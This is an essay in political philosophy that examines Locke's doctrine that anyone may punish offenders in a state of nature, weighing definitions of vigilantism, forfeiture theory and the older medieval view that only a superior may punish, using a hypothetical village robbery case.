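# The natural right to punish and the case against vigilantism

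## What counts as punishment, self-defence and vigilantism

Political philosophers have argued since the seventeenth century about whether private people may punish one another or only governments may punish. The best-known defence of the private right is in the English philosopher John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Locke held that where people share no government, anyone may punish anyone who breaks the moral law, and that a magistrate punishes by this same right, which the members of the community have handed over to him. Philosophers call this the natural executive right. People who punish on their own account under a working government are usually called vigilantes, and whether Locke would have allowed anything they do has long been disputed.

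One case illustrates most of the disagreement. In a village without police or courts, Ann robs Ben of his savings at knifepoint. Cara, a stranger to both, hears of it the next day, satisfies herself that Ann did it, and locks Ann in a barn for a month. She tells Ann that she is being locked up for the robbery.

### Five things Cara could have done

If Cara had come down the road during the robbery and knocked the knife out of Ann's hand, she would have been defending Ben. Defensive force stops a wrong that is under way or about to happen, including a wrong against a stranger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) reports a broad consensus, except among strict pacifists, that such force is sometimes permissible, even when it kills a culpable attacker.

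The philosopher Susanna Siegel points out in *Vigilantism and Political Vision* (2022) that American law requires a reasonable belief in an immediate threat for self-defence, while ordinary speech uses the term more loosely. In the ordinary sense, a woman who faces a beating every morning from someone stronger can defend herself by acting the night before, while he is off his guard. The difference can decide whether someone goes to prison. In 2018 Chrystul Kizer, a seventeen-year-old survivor of sex trafficking in Wisconsin, shot and killed the man who had abused her. The district attorney charged her and said that he could not condone "vigilante justice".

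Cara could also have gone to Ann's house and taken Ben's savings back. This is recovering goods, a form of reparation, which Locke treats as a right separate from the right to punish. Only the person who suffered the loss may demand or waive compensation, though anyone "who finds it just" may help him collect it. Settled legal systems can also allow private recovery. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, in the *Analysis and Contents of Vol. 2* of his *Commentaries*, lists the retaking of goods, along with defence of oneself or one's relations, among the remedies an injured party may carry out himself.

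Arresting Ann would mean holding her until someone with authority could deal with her. Reporting her would mean telling an authority and leaving the rest to them. Modern law allows citizens to make arrests within limits. According to Evan Butts, writing for the Prindle Institute, most American state statutes require the arresting citizen to have direct or immediate knowledge of the crime. Neither arresting nor reporting Ann makes much sense in her village, because nobody there has the authority to deal with her.

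That leaves punishment, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001) describes as something imposed on a supposed offender for a supposed crime, by a person or body that claims the authority to impose it and intends it both to burden and to condemn. A tax burdens people, but that is not its purpose. A parking ticket is meant to deter and need not condemn anyone, so theorists class it as a mere penalty. The description is about state punishment, but it fits Cara well enough if she thinks she has a right to act, because she intends the month to be unwelcome and to express a judgment on what Ann did.

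A locked barn looks the same from outside whether it holds a dangerous person, a suspect awaiting trial or a convict. What makes Ann's month a punishment is that the robbery is over, nobody is coming to try her, and Ben could have had his money back without it. The political philosopher A. John Simmons has a useful line here, which Rebekah Locke (2022), in *Heroes or Villains?*, quotes: punishment "begins where defense leaves off". (John Locke's own usage wobbles. In one passage he names reparation and restraint as the only two grounds for lawfully harming someone, and calls all such harm punishment; a few paragraphs later he separates the right to punish, which everyone has, from the right to reparation, which only the victim has. The later usage is the clearer one.)

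The dispute over private enforcement is mainly about punishment. Brandon del Pozo, a criminologist and former New York police officer, expressed the common view when he told Compact, for *The Dangerous Lure of the Vigilante*, that anyone may defend himself or protect another person in danger, but "nobody but the government has a right to punish". Locke agrees about defence but denies that only the government may punish, at least for people who have no government. Vigilantes often blur defence and punishment. According to the introduction to *Proud to Punish*, they invoke self-defence on behalf of society at large, whereas an ordinary defendant invokes it against a threat to himself.

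### A village with no common judge

Locke calls the condition of people who share no government or common judge the state of nature. It is a relation between people, not necessarily a period in the distant past. Locke says that a Swiss and an Indian who strike a bargain in the woods of America are bound by their promises but remain in a state of nature with each other, as do the rulers of independent countries. Only an agreement to form a single political community ends the state of nature. A shortage of constables therefore isn't enough to put Ann and Cara in one. If their village belongs to a country whose courts sit forty miles away, they have a common judge, however slow and inconvenient, and their case doesn't test Locke's doctrine.

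The law of nature is the set of moral rules that bind people before any government makes law. Its main rule, for Locke, is that no one ought to harm another in "life, health, liberty, or possessions", so Ann has broken it even if the village has no written laws. A public authority is a person or body entitled to judge and enforce on behalf of the whole community. Locke's definition of political power, given in Pomona College's course notes *Locke on rights*, indicates how much this involves. He defines it as a right to make laws with penalties up to death and to use the community's force to carry them out.

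### Three meanings of "Cara may"

Saying that Cara has a right to lock Ann up could mean at least three things, and arguments about vigilantes often shift from one to another. The standard distinctions come from the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) explains them. A person has a *privilege*, or permission, to do something if she has no duty not to do it. She has a *claim* if someone else owes her a duty. She has a *power* if she can change what rights and duties people have, for example by promising, selling or sentencing. She has an *immunity* against anyone who cannot change her rights.

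Ann starts with a claim against everyone that they not lock her up. Locke's natural rights put duties like this on other people. According to Pomona College's notes on Locke and Thomas Hobbes, Hobbes's natural right is only a liberty, so a person may defend her life, but others may still be free to kill her. Locke therefore has to explain, as Hobbes does not, how anyone becomes free of those duties when punishing. A common explanation is forfeiture, the idea that Ann loses her protective claim by robbing Ben.

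If that is right, it shows only that Cara has a permission. A permission alone leaves Ann free to break out of the barn and Ann's sister free to open the door. If they would wrong Cara by doing so, she must also have a claim that others not interfere.

Even a claim against interference would not give Cara the authority to settle whether Ann is guilty. Suppose a neighbour, Dan, believes he saw Ann somewhere else that evening. If Cara has that authority, her verdict obliges Dan to leave the barn door shut although he remains unconvinced. Without it, he has an immunity against her verdict and may act on his own view of the evidence. Courts claim permission to punish, protection from interference and the authority to settle guilt together. It is hard to see how Cara could have that authority on Locke's premises, since he describes the state of nature as one in which all power is reciprocal, "no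 one having more than another". An argument that Ann deserves a month in a barn establishes at most that Cara is permitted to keep her there.

### Where the definitions of vigilantism part

Nearly everyone who writes about vigilantism starts from the phrase "taking the law into one's own hands", but they disagree about what it means. The most widely cited definition comes from the criminologist Les Johnston's *What Is Vigilantism?* (1996), which gives six necessary features. Vigilantism involves planning; its participants are private citizens acting voluntarily; it is a form of "autonomous citizenship" and so a social movement; it uses or threatens force; it arises when people break, or seem likely to break, the norms of an established order; and it offers participants and others some assurance of security. Cara acts alone, so under this definition she is not a vigilante in any village. She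 fits a shorter definition given by Johnston in *Vigilantism*, which requires only that private citizens use or threaten force to control crime or disorder.

The philosopher Travis Dumsday (2009), in *On Cheering Charles Bronson*, kept violence as a requirement for vigilantism but dropped the requirement of a social movement. His vigilante may be a single agent, but must not be willingly accountable to the state, must act only against the actual or alleged perpetrators, must follow some set of "minimally defensible values", and must be motivated at least partly by what he takes to be justice or the good of the community. Regina Bateson (2021), in *The Politics of Vigilantism*, wanted a definition that political scientists could use to count and compare cases. She defined vigilantism as "the extralegal prevention, investigation, or punishment of offenses", which requires neither force nor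 any particular motive.

In *Vigilantism and the Rule of Law*, Chris MacDonald (2026) recalls his earlier definition of vigilantes as people who lack formal authority and try to impose punishment for real or perceived wrongs, typically with violence. He now thinks this is too narrow, because some vigilantes try to prevent wrongs instead of waiting to punish them. In this paper he uses the term "classical vigilantism" for a civilian's unauthorised violence to punish or prevent wrongdoing, in a community-minded pursuit of justice.

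The differences are easiest to see on cases near the edge.

| | An unarmed neighbourhood watch that phones the police | Posting a suspect's name and photograph online | Killing the brother of your brother's killer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnston | No: no force | No: no force | No: it offers nobody else security |
| Dumsday | No: no violence, and it answers to the state | No: no violence | No: the victim did nothing |
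| Bateson | Depends on what "extralegal" means | Probably, if it counts as extralegal | Yes, as MacDonald reads her |
| MacDonald | No: neither punishment nor violence | Yes on his earlier definition, no on the classical one | No: the motive is personal |

Online exposure challenges the requirement that vigilantism involve force. In one case MacDonald describes, Twitter users working from a blurry photograph misidentified a man as a cyclist who had attacked people in a park near Washington. Strangers threatened him, and police sent patrol cars to his neighbourhood to protect him, but nobody physically attacked him. MacDonald argues that economic harm can be as bad for its target as physical harm, and notes that online crowds nearly always demand that the offender lose his job. He still worries that a definition that doesn't require violence would include too much, such as keeping a record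 of a neighbour's parking violations. *Understanding Cyber-Vigilantism* (2016) instead uses Johnston's account as a guide to build a separate definition for online cases.

The neighbourhood watch shows how little agreement there is about whether vigilantism must be illegal. Johnston does not assume that vigilantes break the law, partly because it can be hard to say what the law is, for example when a jury acquits a vigilante against the evidence. MacDonald thinks vigilantes almost always break the law. The legal scholar Paul Robinson (2015), in *The Moral Vigilante and Her Cousins in the Shadows*, defines them as having no legal justification, although they may have a moral one. Siegel shows that Bateson's word "extralegal" settles very little. If it means "illegal", vigilantism includes stamping on a neighbour's flowerbed because he insulted your dog; if it means "neither required nor forbidden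 by law", vigilantism includes fitting a second lock to your front door. Bateson needs the word to mean that someone is taking over or challenging a function of the state, but that is the idea it was supposed to explain.

Bateson, unlike the others, counts the vendetta as vigilantism. MacDonald objects that most social scientists treat vigilantism as impersonal, a defence of the community's norms. But personal and impersonal motives are hard to separate in practice. If Ben hunts Ann down a week later, angry about his savings and also convinced that robbers should not get away with it, he is a vigilante under Dumsday's definition, because justice need only be one of his motives.

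The most useful sense of "vigilantism" for the question about Cara is a broad one, close to Bateson's but with "unauthorised" in place of "extralegal". In this sense, vigilantism is unauthorised action by private persons to prevent, investigate or punish what they take to be wrongdoing, whether or not they use force and whether or not they are right.

### What makes it political

Siegel thinks the definitions overlook what gives vigilantism its larger political meaning, since many of the things vigilantes do could, in another setting, be private quarrels. She argues that a vigilante acts to immediately realign power in a community in accordance with a *political vision*, by which she means a person's mix of beliefs, values and fears about how public life should go. The vision need not be worked out or admirable. In 2018 Michael Drejka walked up to a woman sitting in her car in a Florida car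 park and berated her for parking illegally. When her partner came out of the shop and exchanged words with him, Drejka shot him dead. On Siegel's reading, Drejka had cast himself as a defender of the law, and the woman as a problem for the public, before he drew the gun.

On this analysis, vigilantism need not be violent or illegal. It includes the Black Panthers, who in the late 1960s followed police officers around Oakland with guns they could lawfully carry and recited the penal code when they saw harassment. It also includes activists who turn a neglected pothole into a duck pond. Locke had nothing like that in mind, and anyone interested mainly in punishment will find the category too wide. But the analysis brings out a feature of Cara's act that the other definitions miss. If she locked Ann up as a favour to Ben, the matter would concern only the three of them. If she did it because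 robbers are a danger to the village and somebody has to deal with them, she is acting in the village's name, though no one there asked her to. Ann may well object less to being locked in the barn than to a neighbour assuming authority over her.

### The same act in a village with a court

Now suppose the village has a constable and a court, but everything else is the same. Ann robs Ben, and Cara gathers the same evidence and locks Ann in the same barn for a month. Many people who would excuse Cara in the first village would want her charged in the second. Calling her a vigilante does not explain why. The word hardly fitted her before and fits her now because there is someone whose authorisation she lacks, but that does not explain why she needs it. Ann is exactly as guilty as she was. If she lost her claim not to be locked up when she robbed Ben, the arrival of a constable does not obviously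 restore it. Anyone who thinks Cara had permission to punish in the first village has to explain how she lost it in the second, and anyone who thinks she never had it has to explain how the court got its own.

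## Locke's argument that anyone may punish in a state of nature

The first village has no offices, so if Cara may lock Ann up, her permission can't come from holding one. In *Two Treatises of Government*, Locke thought that it came from the law of nature, which gave the same permission to Ben, Dan and any passing stranger. He twice called this a strange doctrine. His main argument for it is section 7 of the second treatise, which is one short paragraph. The argument is easier to judge with its steps laid out, including step 3, which he left unstated.

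1. In the state of nature a law of nature binds everyone, and it forbids them to harm one another in life, health, liberty or possessions.
2. A law about how people should behave in this world would be in vain if nobody had the power to enforce it.
3. The law of nature is not in vain.
4. So somebody in the state of nature has the power to enforce it, which includes punishing those who break it.
5. By nature, nobody has authority over anybody else.
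6. So whatever one person may do to enforce the law of nature, everyone may do.
7. So everyone may punish those who break it.

In steps 5 and 6, Locke argues that if anyone may punish, everyone may, but this doesn't establish that anyone may. Someone who thinks that punishing requires authority can accept this argument from equality and still conclude that, where nobody has authority, nobody may punish. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke's Political Philosophy*, the German jurist Samuel Pufendorf held that punishment made no sense without an established legal order. Locke needs steps 2 to 4 to answer him.

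Locke's reasons for steps 2 and 3 are partly religious. People are the workmanship of a wise maker who wants them preserved, and a wise maker would not issue a pointless law. Without the maker, the steps look weaker. For example, the rule against being ungrateful to a friend isn't pointless merely because nobody may punish ingratitude. It still guides people who want to behave well and gives the friend grounds for complaint. Simmons thinks Locke also has secular arguments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simmons takes Locke's most basic principle to be that mankind should be preserved as far as possible. That principle suggests a better defence of step 3. The rule against robbery exists to keep people safe, and it can't do that if robbers can ignore it with impunity.

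Even so, step 4 moves quickly from enforcing a law to punishing people who break it. Ben could have fought Ann off, or his neighbours could have helped him take his savings back. Either would have enforced the law of nature without punishing her. Locke therefore has to hold that defence and reparation don't protect people well enough without punishment. He is probably right, since a robber who at worst has to return the money has little reason to stop robbing. But this is a claim about what deters people, and the argument of section 7 depends on it more than on any claim about equality. If good locks and prompt repayment were enough to keep robbers away from a village, that argument would not justify even one night in the barn as punishment.

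Step 6 also has a gap. Natural equality rules out natural superiors, but someone could still acquire a special standing because of what has happened. If Ann promises Ben a day's work, only Ben can release her, although he is no more her superior than Cara is. A robbery also happens between two people, so if Ann robs Ben, he might gain a right against her that Cara lacks.

### The argument from the foreigner

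Two sections later Locke also argues from a practice his readers already accepted, the punishment of foreigners by states. If an Indian visiting Holland kills someone there, hardly anyone doubts that the Dutch may punish him. But Dutch laws bind the Dutch because they were made by a legislature with authority over them. The visitor has never been under that legislature, and to him its members are "men without authority". If their laws do not give the Dutch the right to punish him, Locke argues, it can only be the right that any human being has over another who breaks the law of nature. So anyone who rejects the natural right has to find another source for the magistrate's right to punish foreigners.

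An obvious reply is that the Indian agreed to Dutch law by coming to Holland, and Locke's own account of consent supports this. In section 119 of the *Second Treatise of Government*, he says that people tacitly consent to obey a government while they enjoy any part of its territory, even if they only lodge there for a week or travel freely on the highway. On that view, Dutch law binds the Indian while he is in Holland, which Locke denies in section 9.

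Locke narrows the conflict in section 122, where he says that a foreigner who lives quietly under a government must obey its laws but does not become a member of the society. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simmons accordingly counts visiting aliens among those who remain in a state of nature even where there is a legitimate government. But the problem with section 9 remains, because a visitor who has agreed to obey the laws without joining the society may well have agreed to the penalties too.

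Consent also explains some punishments that the natural right cannot. States punish foreigners for smuggling brandy, for example, but evading a duty on brandy does not seem to break any law of nature. Tacit consent would justify punishing the smuggler as well as the thief. The seminar notes from Pomona College raise the same difficulty for the natural right in the case of citizens, since a right to punish thieves and murderers does not obviously extend to jaywalkers or people who pay their taxes late.

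Not every wrongdoer has consented to be punished. A raider who lands at night to burn a village has not agreed to its laws by stepping onto the beach, nor has a man who arranges a murder from across the border. If the villagers catch the raider the next morning, when he no longer threatens anyone, many people would think they may punish him, and his consent cannot be the reason. Simmons, in *Locke on the Death Penalty* (1994), takes the Nuremberg trials as a modern example, in which foreigners punished people for moral wrongs that had not been illegal when and where they were committed. Simmons thinks Locke's position provides a philosophical foundation for such trials.

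Locke's argument works better with a raider than with a guest. The raider's case shows that some right to punish does not depend on the offender's agreement. Locke also wants to show that each person holds this right individually. For that, he has to assume that a community can have no right over outsiders that its members lacked before they formed it. Someone who thinks that courts get their right to punish from the job they do, or from how fairly they do it, will not accept that assumption.

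### Grotius and the pirates

The doctrine was less new than Locke made it sound. In 1603 a Dutch captain seized a Portuguese merchant ship near Singapore, and the Dutch East India Company wanted a defence of the seizure. The jurist Hugo Grotius (1583–1645) wrote one. He had to explain, among other things, how a trading company could punish the Portuguese in waters where no court had jurisdiction. He argued that nobody can transfer what he does not have, so if states have a right to punish, they must have received it from private people, who had it first. He supported this with the example of foreigners, whom states punish although civil law binds only those who have consented to it. Locke makes almost the same argument in section 9, but he cannot have read Grotius's version in print, because most of the manuscript remained unpublished until 1868.

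Locke's contemporaries did have Grotius's *The Rights of War and Peace* (1625), in which Grotius is more careful. He says we can know by reason that a wrongdoer may be punished, but not who should punish him. A superior is the most suitable person, but others may do it too, because a wrongdoer has in a sense put himself below everyone who is innocent of a similar crime. Grotius thought courts had since taken over most of this liberty, with good reason, because people judge badly when they have been hurt. The liberty survived in places without courts, such as the open sea. He mentions the young Julius Caesar, then a private citizen, who hunted down the pirates who had kidnapped him and executed them when the provincial governor was slow to act.

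*Is Modern Liberty Ancient?* (2010) traces Grotius's theory of natural rights mainly to Roman law and ethics. In *Beyond Strict Justice*, Geddert argues that punishment fits awkwardly into any theory built on individual rights. An offender can hardly claim punishment as his own right, and a right to punish gives its holder little guidance on how to use it. Cara could know that she may punish Ann without knowing whether Ben can call off the punishment or whether a month is too long.

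### What Ben can forgive

Locke clearly answers the first of these questions by separating the right to punish, which Ben shares with everyone, from the right to reparation, which is Ben's alone. If Ben takes pity on Ann and tells her to keep the money, he cancels only her debt, and Cara may still lock her up. And if Cara and everyone else in the village decide not to punish Ann, Ben can still demand his savings.

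Locke derives the right to reparation and the right to punish from different sources. Ben may take back what he lost because he has a right to preserve himself. Cara may punish the robber because everyone has a right to preserve mankind, and a robber at large endangers people she has never met. This difference also explains why a magistrate, who holds the common right of punishing, may pardon a criminal when the public good does not require punishment but cannot cancel the debt the criminal owes his victim.

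The separation would be less clear under a government. Notes from Pomona College point out that the state controls how much force anyone may use to collect a debt. If Ben refuses to forgive the debt and the state refuses to enforce it, he keeps his right to the money but never receives it.

### How long in the barn

In section 8, Locke says that the punisher must act as calm reason and conscience dictate, not on "passionate heats", and may impose only what is proportionate to the offence, meaning as much as will serve for reparation and restraint. In section 12, he asks whether people in a state of nature may punish lesser crimes with death. He replies that a punishment may be severe enough to make the offender regret his crime as "an ill bargain" and to make others afraid of copying him.

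Locke holds that a murderer has in effect declared war on everyone and may be killed like a lion or a tiger. Elsewhere he writes as if any unjust use of force puts the offender in a state of war and so exposes him to death. Simmons, in *Locke on the Death Penalty*, attributes those passages to political rhetoric and treats section 12 as Locke's considered view. Simmons credits the philosopher Brian Calvert with correcting the idea that Locke wanted the death penalty for a wide range of offences.

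Rough figures can illustrate "an ill bargain". Say that Ann took twenty pounds, that the village catches one robber in four, and that a robber who is caught has to give the money back. Ann keeps the twenty pounds three times out of four, so the punishment must be worse for her than losing sixty pounds to make robbery a bad bargain. If a constable helped the village catch one robber in two, a punishment worse than losing twenty pounds would be enough. Fewer robbers would presumably be caught in a state of nature, so deterrence there would require a harsher punishment for the same robbery. Yet Locke says in section 12 that an offence may be punished "equally" there and in a commonwealth, and he does not mention the chance of being caught.

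Locke writes that the punisher may "retribute" to the criminal what is proportionate, and the word suggests retribution, the idea that wrongdoers should suffer because they deserve to. Simmons takes the passage as evidence that Locke combined retribution with deterrence. The political theorist Alex Tuckness disagrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he surveyed other seventeenth-century writers on natural rights and found that they commonly used words like "retribute" in theories that rejected retribution in the modern sense. On his reading, a proportionate punishment is whatever will compensate victims, protect the public and deter future crime.

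Tuckness's reading is better supported, because Locke immediately adds that reparation and restraint are the only two reasons for which one person may lawfully harm another. But if Ann's sentence depends only on what will deter robbers, as Tuckness's reading implies, she could get a longer one because her neighbours are bad at catching people. On Simmons's reading, she could at least object that she did not deserve the extra time.

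### Losing a right by breaking the law

So far Cara's permission rests on the good that punishing Ann would do. Simmons thinks this is not enough. Michael Green's notes for a Pomona College seminar, *Waldron on Locke* (2014), set out Simmons's objection. Locke argues that people may do whatever is necessary to preserve mankind, that punishing crimes is necessary for this, and that people may therefore punish every crime. But preserving mankind does not require punishing every crime. Suppose that Ann is about to emigrate, nobody else has heard of the robbery, and she is too ashamed to rob anyone again. A month in the barn would then protect nobody.

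Green tries to repair the argument. He reasons that punishment is an acceptable practice because punishing most crimes is necessary. The few offenders whose punishment isn't necessary are just as guilty as the others, so punishing them is no more unjust. That seems right, but one of his students asked why Locke needed to mention the preservation of mankind at all if guilty people have no complaint when they are punished. The second half of the repaired argument already relies on the idea of forfeiture.

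Locke's other account of why punishing is permissible is forfeiture. Ann lost her claim not to be locked up when she robbed Ben. Forfeiting a right differs from giving it away. Locke held that people cannot give anyone the right to kill or enslave them, because they have no right to kill or enslave themselves, but that they can lose their protection against being killed or enslaved. Pomona College's *Locke on forfeiture and war* (2014) suggests two differences. A person has to intend and declare that they are giving a right away, but an offender can forfeit one without meaning to. People also give rights away by doing something permitted, but forfeit them by doing something forbidden.

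Locke thinks a crime has this effect because criminals, unlike young children, can understand the law of nature but refuse to live by it. He argues that other people cannot live safely with someone like that, and may treat him as they would a dangerous animal. This argument fits a murderer better than it fits Ann, who has committed one robbery. It also goes too far for some of Locke's own purposes, since a dangerous animal has no right to a proportionate sentence. According to Pomona College's notes, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron thinks that much of what Locke says about treating criminals makes sense only if they have kept some of their rights. The sensible version of the argument is therefore that Ann has lost her claim against a month's confinement, or something like it, and has kept her other rights.

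Simmons (1991), in *Locke and the right to punish*, defended the natural right to punish by appealing to forfeiture, and he remains one of the doctrine's main advocates. Forfeiture is attractive because it justifies Ann's loss of liberty by something she did, which was to take away Ben's. A calculation about the village's safety would not do this, because it would apply equally well to an innocent person whose imprisonment happened to frighten robbers. Bell and Wellman, in *Rights Forfeiture theory*, similarly argue that retribution and deterrence are worthwhile aims that punishment might serve, but that only forfeiture explains why punishing a wrongdoer does not violate her rights.

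### Why Cara?

Even if all of this is correct and Ann has no complaint, it does not follow that Cara may lock her up. Steinhoff (2015), in *Shortcomings of and Alternatives to the Rights-Forfeiture Theory of Justified Self-Defense*, gives the example of a five-hundred-year-old oak tree. The tree has no right not to be cut down, but that alone does not justify cutting it down.

Defenders of forfeiture can reply that punishment must also serve a worthwhile purpose, which felling an ancient tree often does not. Steinhoff answers with another case. Jill is about to murder Bill. Gabi, who knows nothing of this and believes Jill to be innocent, shoots her in the arm for money and so happens to save Bill's life. Jill can hardly demand compensation. The shot was proportionate and served an excellent purpose, but Gabi still acted wrongly. Similarly, if a neighbour in the village who had never heard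 of the robbery locked Ann in the barn out of spite, Ann might have no right to object, but he would still be acting wrongly.

Steinhoff accepts that people forfeit rights but denies that forfeiture is enough to justify harming a wrongdoer, because some of the limits on doing so exist to protect other people. Anyone about to harm a person who seems guilty should take reasonable care to check that she is not innocent. Cara satisfied herself that Ann was the robber, so she met this requirement, but the spiteful neighbour did not.

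Rosebury, in *The Theory of the Offender’s Forfeited Right*, doubts that forfeiture adds much even when the punisher is careful. If a man's income rises above a certain level, the government may tax him more. Saying that he has "forfeited" his right to keep the money would only repeat that the government may now take it. Rosebury suspects that much talk of forfeiture in punishment is like this. He also rejects the comparison with self-defence. A person under attack has no serious option except to fight back, so the attacker is in that sense the cause of his own injuries. Rosebury is writing about states, which have a range of options once a crime is over, but Cara has options too. She could shame Ann, warn the neighbours or do nothing, so if she chooses the barn she has to justify that choice. On Rosebury's view, forfeiture conveys at most that an offender cannot reasonably complain, which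 does not entail that anyone is justified in punishing her.

Green also separates these two questions in the notes from Pomona College, asking why we have a right to punish and why punishing someone does her no injustice. Forfeiture answers the second. He admits that the distinction may not matter, since if we can punish Ann without injustice, it is natural to say that we have a right to punish her. The cases of Gabi and the spiteful neighbour suggest that the distinction does matter.

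Müller (2019), in *International Crimes and the Right to Punish*, distinguishes two views that scholars find in Locke. One is that everybody has a general right to punish offenders. The other is that the right is special, because a criminal forfeits her rights to her victim and only he may punish her, though he can enlist willing helpers. Simmons noticed in 1991 that Locke sometimes writes as if the right were special. If it is, Cara needed Ben's permission, which she never asked for.

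Simmons answers that the general view is both Locke's main one and the more defensible. In *Locke on the Death Penalty* he says that all persons share the right to punish, even people outside a society, since they never agreed to leave punishment to its magistrate. Ann therefore lost her protection against everyone, not only Ben, and Cara needs no special connection with her to punish her.

One reason to think that anyone may punish is that a murder victim is dead, so if the right belonged only to him, nobody could exercise it unless he had somehow passed it on. Locke's own reason is that a crime is "a trespass against the whole species" and not only against the person it injures. Suppose Ann robs Ben. She has shown everyone in the village that she is prepared to rob, which may frighten Cara. But frightening Cara is not the same as wronging her, and only a wrong to Cara would straightforwardly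 explain why Cara owes Ann less than before. Simmons's position depends on the claim that people hold their rights against everyone on condition that they respect everyone else's. That is plausible, but someone who thinks Ann wronged only Ben has been given no strong reason to accept it.

If one does accept it, the parts of the argument support one another better than the critics of forfeiture allow. Forfeiture removes Ann's objection. The safety of other people gives Cara a reason to act, which the spiteful neighbour did not have. Because people are equal, no one can claim that the job was his and not hers. Rosebury and Steinhoff are right that none of these would be enough alone, but together they permit Cara to punish, provided that she has taken care over the evidence and that the month will do some good.

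If Ann commits a crime in Locke's state of nature, Cara may punish her, but so may Dan and everyone else, and none of them has priority. Locke's limit on severity presumably applies to the total punishment, since otherwise each of Ann's neighbours could impose a month in turn. Once one person has punished her, then, no one else may. If Cara thinks a month is right and Dan thinks a week, Ann's sentence depends on which of them reaches her first. Müller (2024), in *The Authority to Punish*, argues that equals have to exercise the natural right competitively, and that such competition is incompatible with their equal status as moral authorities. She takes this as a reason to leave the state of nature, not to deny that anyone there has the right.

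The villagers also can't escape the race by saying that Ann, as a robber, keeps her claim not to be locked up and loses only her immunity against having that claim removed. Ann would then be safe until someone with the power to pass sentence removed the claim. Under a government, only the court has that power. In the first village, nobody has more power than anybody else, so either no one can pass sentence or everyone can.

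### What punishing would cost Cara

Cara's permission to punish might also be a duty. Locke says in section 6 that people ought to preserve the rest of mankind as much as they can, and in section 8 he treats punishing as a way of doing that. If she does have a duty to punish, Cara might be doing wrong by staying at home after learning about the robbery.

However, Locke limits the duty to preserve others to cases where a person's "own preservation comes not in competition". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tuckness holds that if nobody in the state of nature has to risk his life for another, then presumably nobody has to punish when the attempt would endanger his life. Ann owns a knife and has shown that she will use it. Cara may go after her, but if Cara declines, Ben could not accuse her of failing in a duty.

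It is less clear whether Cara must accept burdens that don't threaten her life. For a month she has to feed Ann, guard the barn and go without using it. Locke's condition mentions only threats to her life, so on a strict reading she would have to give up a good part of her harvest to punish a robbery that did not affect her. It seems more natural to say that a stranger may be asked for some help but not that much, though section 6 contains no rule for deciding how much.

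In *Punishment, Property, and the Limits of Altruism*, Tuckness uses the limit to explain why Locke so often says that a government's power is for the protection of its own citizens. Independent countries are in a state of nature with one another, so on the usual interpretation a state may punish crimes anywhere in the world, just as Cara may punish a crime against a stranger. Tuckness thinks the two cases differ. People in a state of nature were never obliged to risk their lives to punish wrongs done to foreigners, so they might reasonably refuse to give a government the power to risk their lives for that purpose.

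Tuckness thinks Locke's argument, among other weaknesses, puts too much emphasis on self-preservation. Putting self-preservation first makes little difference when three neighbours can overpower a lone robber. But when the village faces an armed gang, every villager may have a good excuse for staying indoors, even though each still holds a full right to punish. Locke acknowledges in section 126 of the *Second Treatise of Government* that offenders who can resist by force often make punishment dangerous to those who attempt it. He had said earlier that the law of nature would be in vain if nobody had the power to enforce it. Against a strong enough gang, a law that everyone is allowed to enforce but nobody is obliged to may not protect Ben any better than a law nobody has the power to enforce.

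## The older view that only a superior may punish

Locke expected some readers to find his doctrine "very strange" because the usual view was that only a superior could punish. Fathers punished children, masters punished servants, magistrates punished subjects, and God could punish anyone. Each had a rank or an office that placed the offender under him. Cara has neither, so on this view she lacks the power to sentence Ann.

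Grotius lists several defenders of this view in *On Punishments*, a chapter of his 1625 book, including the Spanish theologians Francisco de Vitoria and Luis de Molina. By his account, they thought that a prince may go to war to punish an offender only if the offender has wronged him or his subjects, or already falls under his jurisdiction, because the power to punish comes from civil authority. Grotius objected that enemies would then have no right to punish each other by war, although all nations accepted that they did. This objection is weaker than it looks, because someone who ties punishment to jurisdiction can reply that those nations are simply fighting their enemies and calling it punishment.

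### Hales and Aquinas on killing a criminal

Medieval theologians discussed a harder case than a month in a barn. Alexander of Hales, a Franciscan who taught in Paris and died in 1245, asked in his *Summa Theologica* whether a person without authority sins if he kills a criminal out of love of justice. Hales answered that he does. Taking someone's property without the owner's will and authority is always wrong, and a life belongs to God, who alone can give it. Anyone who deliberately kills therefore needs God's authority, which can come through the law or through an inner inspiration. (The exception for inspiration is an awkward one, since a vigilante may easily believe that God has inspired him.)

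Hales also considered the objection that if the law says a criminal should die, whoever kills him is acting according to the law. This objection applies to Ann as well as to murderers. Hales replied that guilt is enough to make the criminal's death lawful, but that a lawful killer also needs a just cause, a just order and a just state of mind. The cause is just if the criminal deserves to die. The order is just if the killer has authority and the criminal has already been convicted. By these standards Ann's guilt gives Cara a just cause, but Cara has no authority and nobody has convicted Ann. Steinhoff makes a similar point about forfeiture with his case of Gabi, who shoots a would-be murderer for money. But Steinhoff asks the punisher to take care over the evidence, whereas Hales requires the punisher to hold an office.

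Thomas Aquinas (1225–1274) took up the same question in his *Summa Theologiae*. He argued that killing a wrongdoer is lawful only so far as it serves the welfare of the whole community, and that only people with public authority may do it because that welfare is in their care. He compared them to a physician, who may cut off a decayed limb once he has been entrusted with the health of the whole body. Aquinas and Hales both quote a sentence from medieval church law, which Aquinas credits to Augustine, saying that a private person who kills a wrongdoer is a murderer, all the more because he has dared to "usurp a power which God has not given him".

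Aquinas compared sinners to beasts, which seems to imply that anyone may kill a sinner, since anyone may kill a dangerous wild beast. He replied that a sinner, unlike a beast, has the same nature as good people, so only a public authority may condemn him. He added that killing a domestic animal also requires authority, because its owner suffers a loss. Gary Hartenburg, writing for Mere Orthodoxy, is not sure which distinction settles the matter, but he suggests that Aquinas sees the sinner as something like a domestic animal, still part of human society and in the care of its rulers. If that is right, Aquinas's comparison differs from Locke's, which likens a murderer to a lion or a tiger that anyone may kill because it belongs to nobody.

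Aquinas gives his best argument in reply to another objection, that killing evildoers serves the common good and so deserves praise whoever does it. He agrees that private people may do anything for the common good that harms nobody. Cara may warn her neighbours about Ann or keep watch on the road at night. But if an act harms one person for the sake of the rest, someone has to decide what to take from the parts for the welfare of the whole, and that decision belongs to whoever has charge of the whole. Locking Ann in the barn takes a month of her life to make other people safer. This argument does not depend on God's ownership of human life, and it applies to imprisonment as well as execution.

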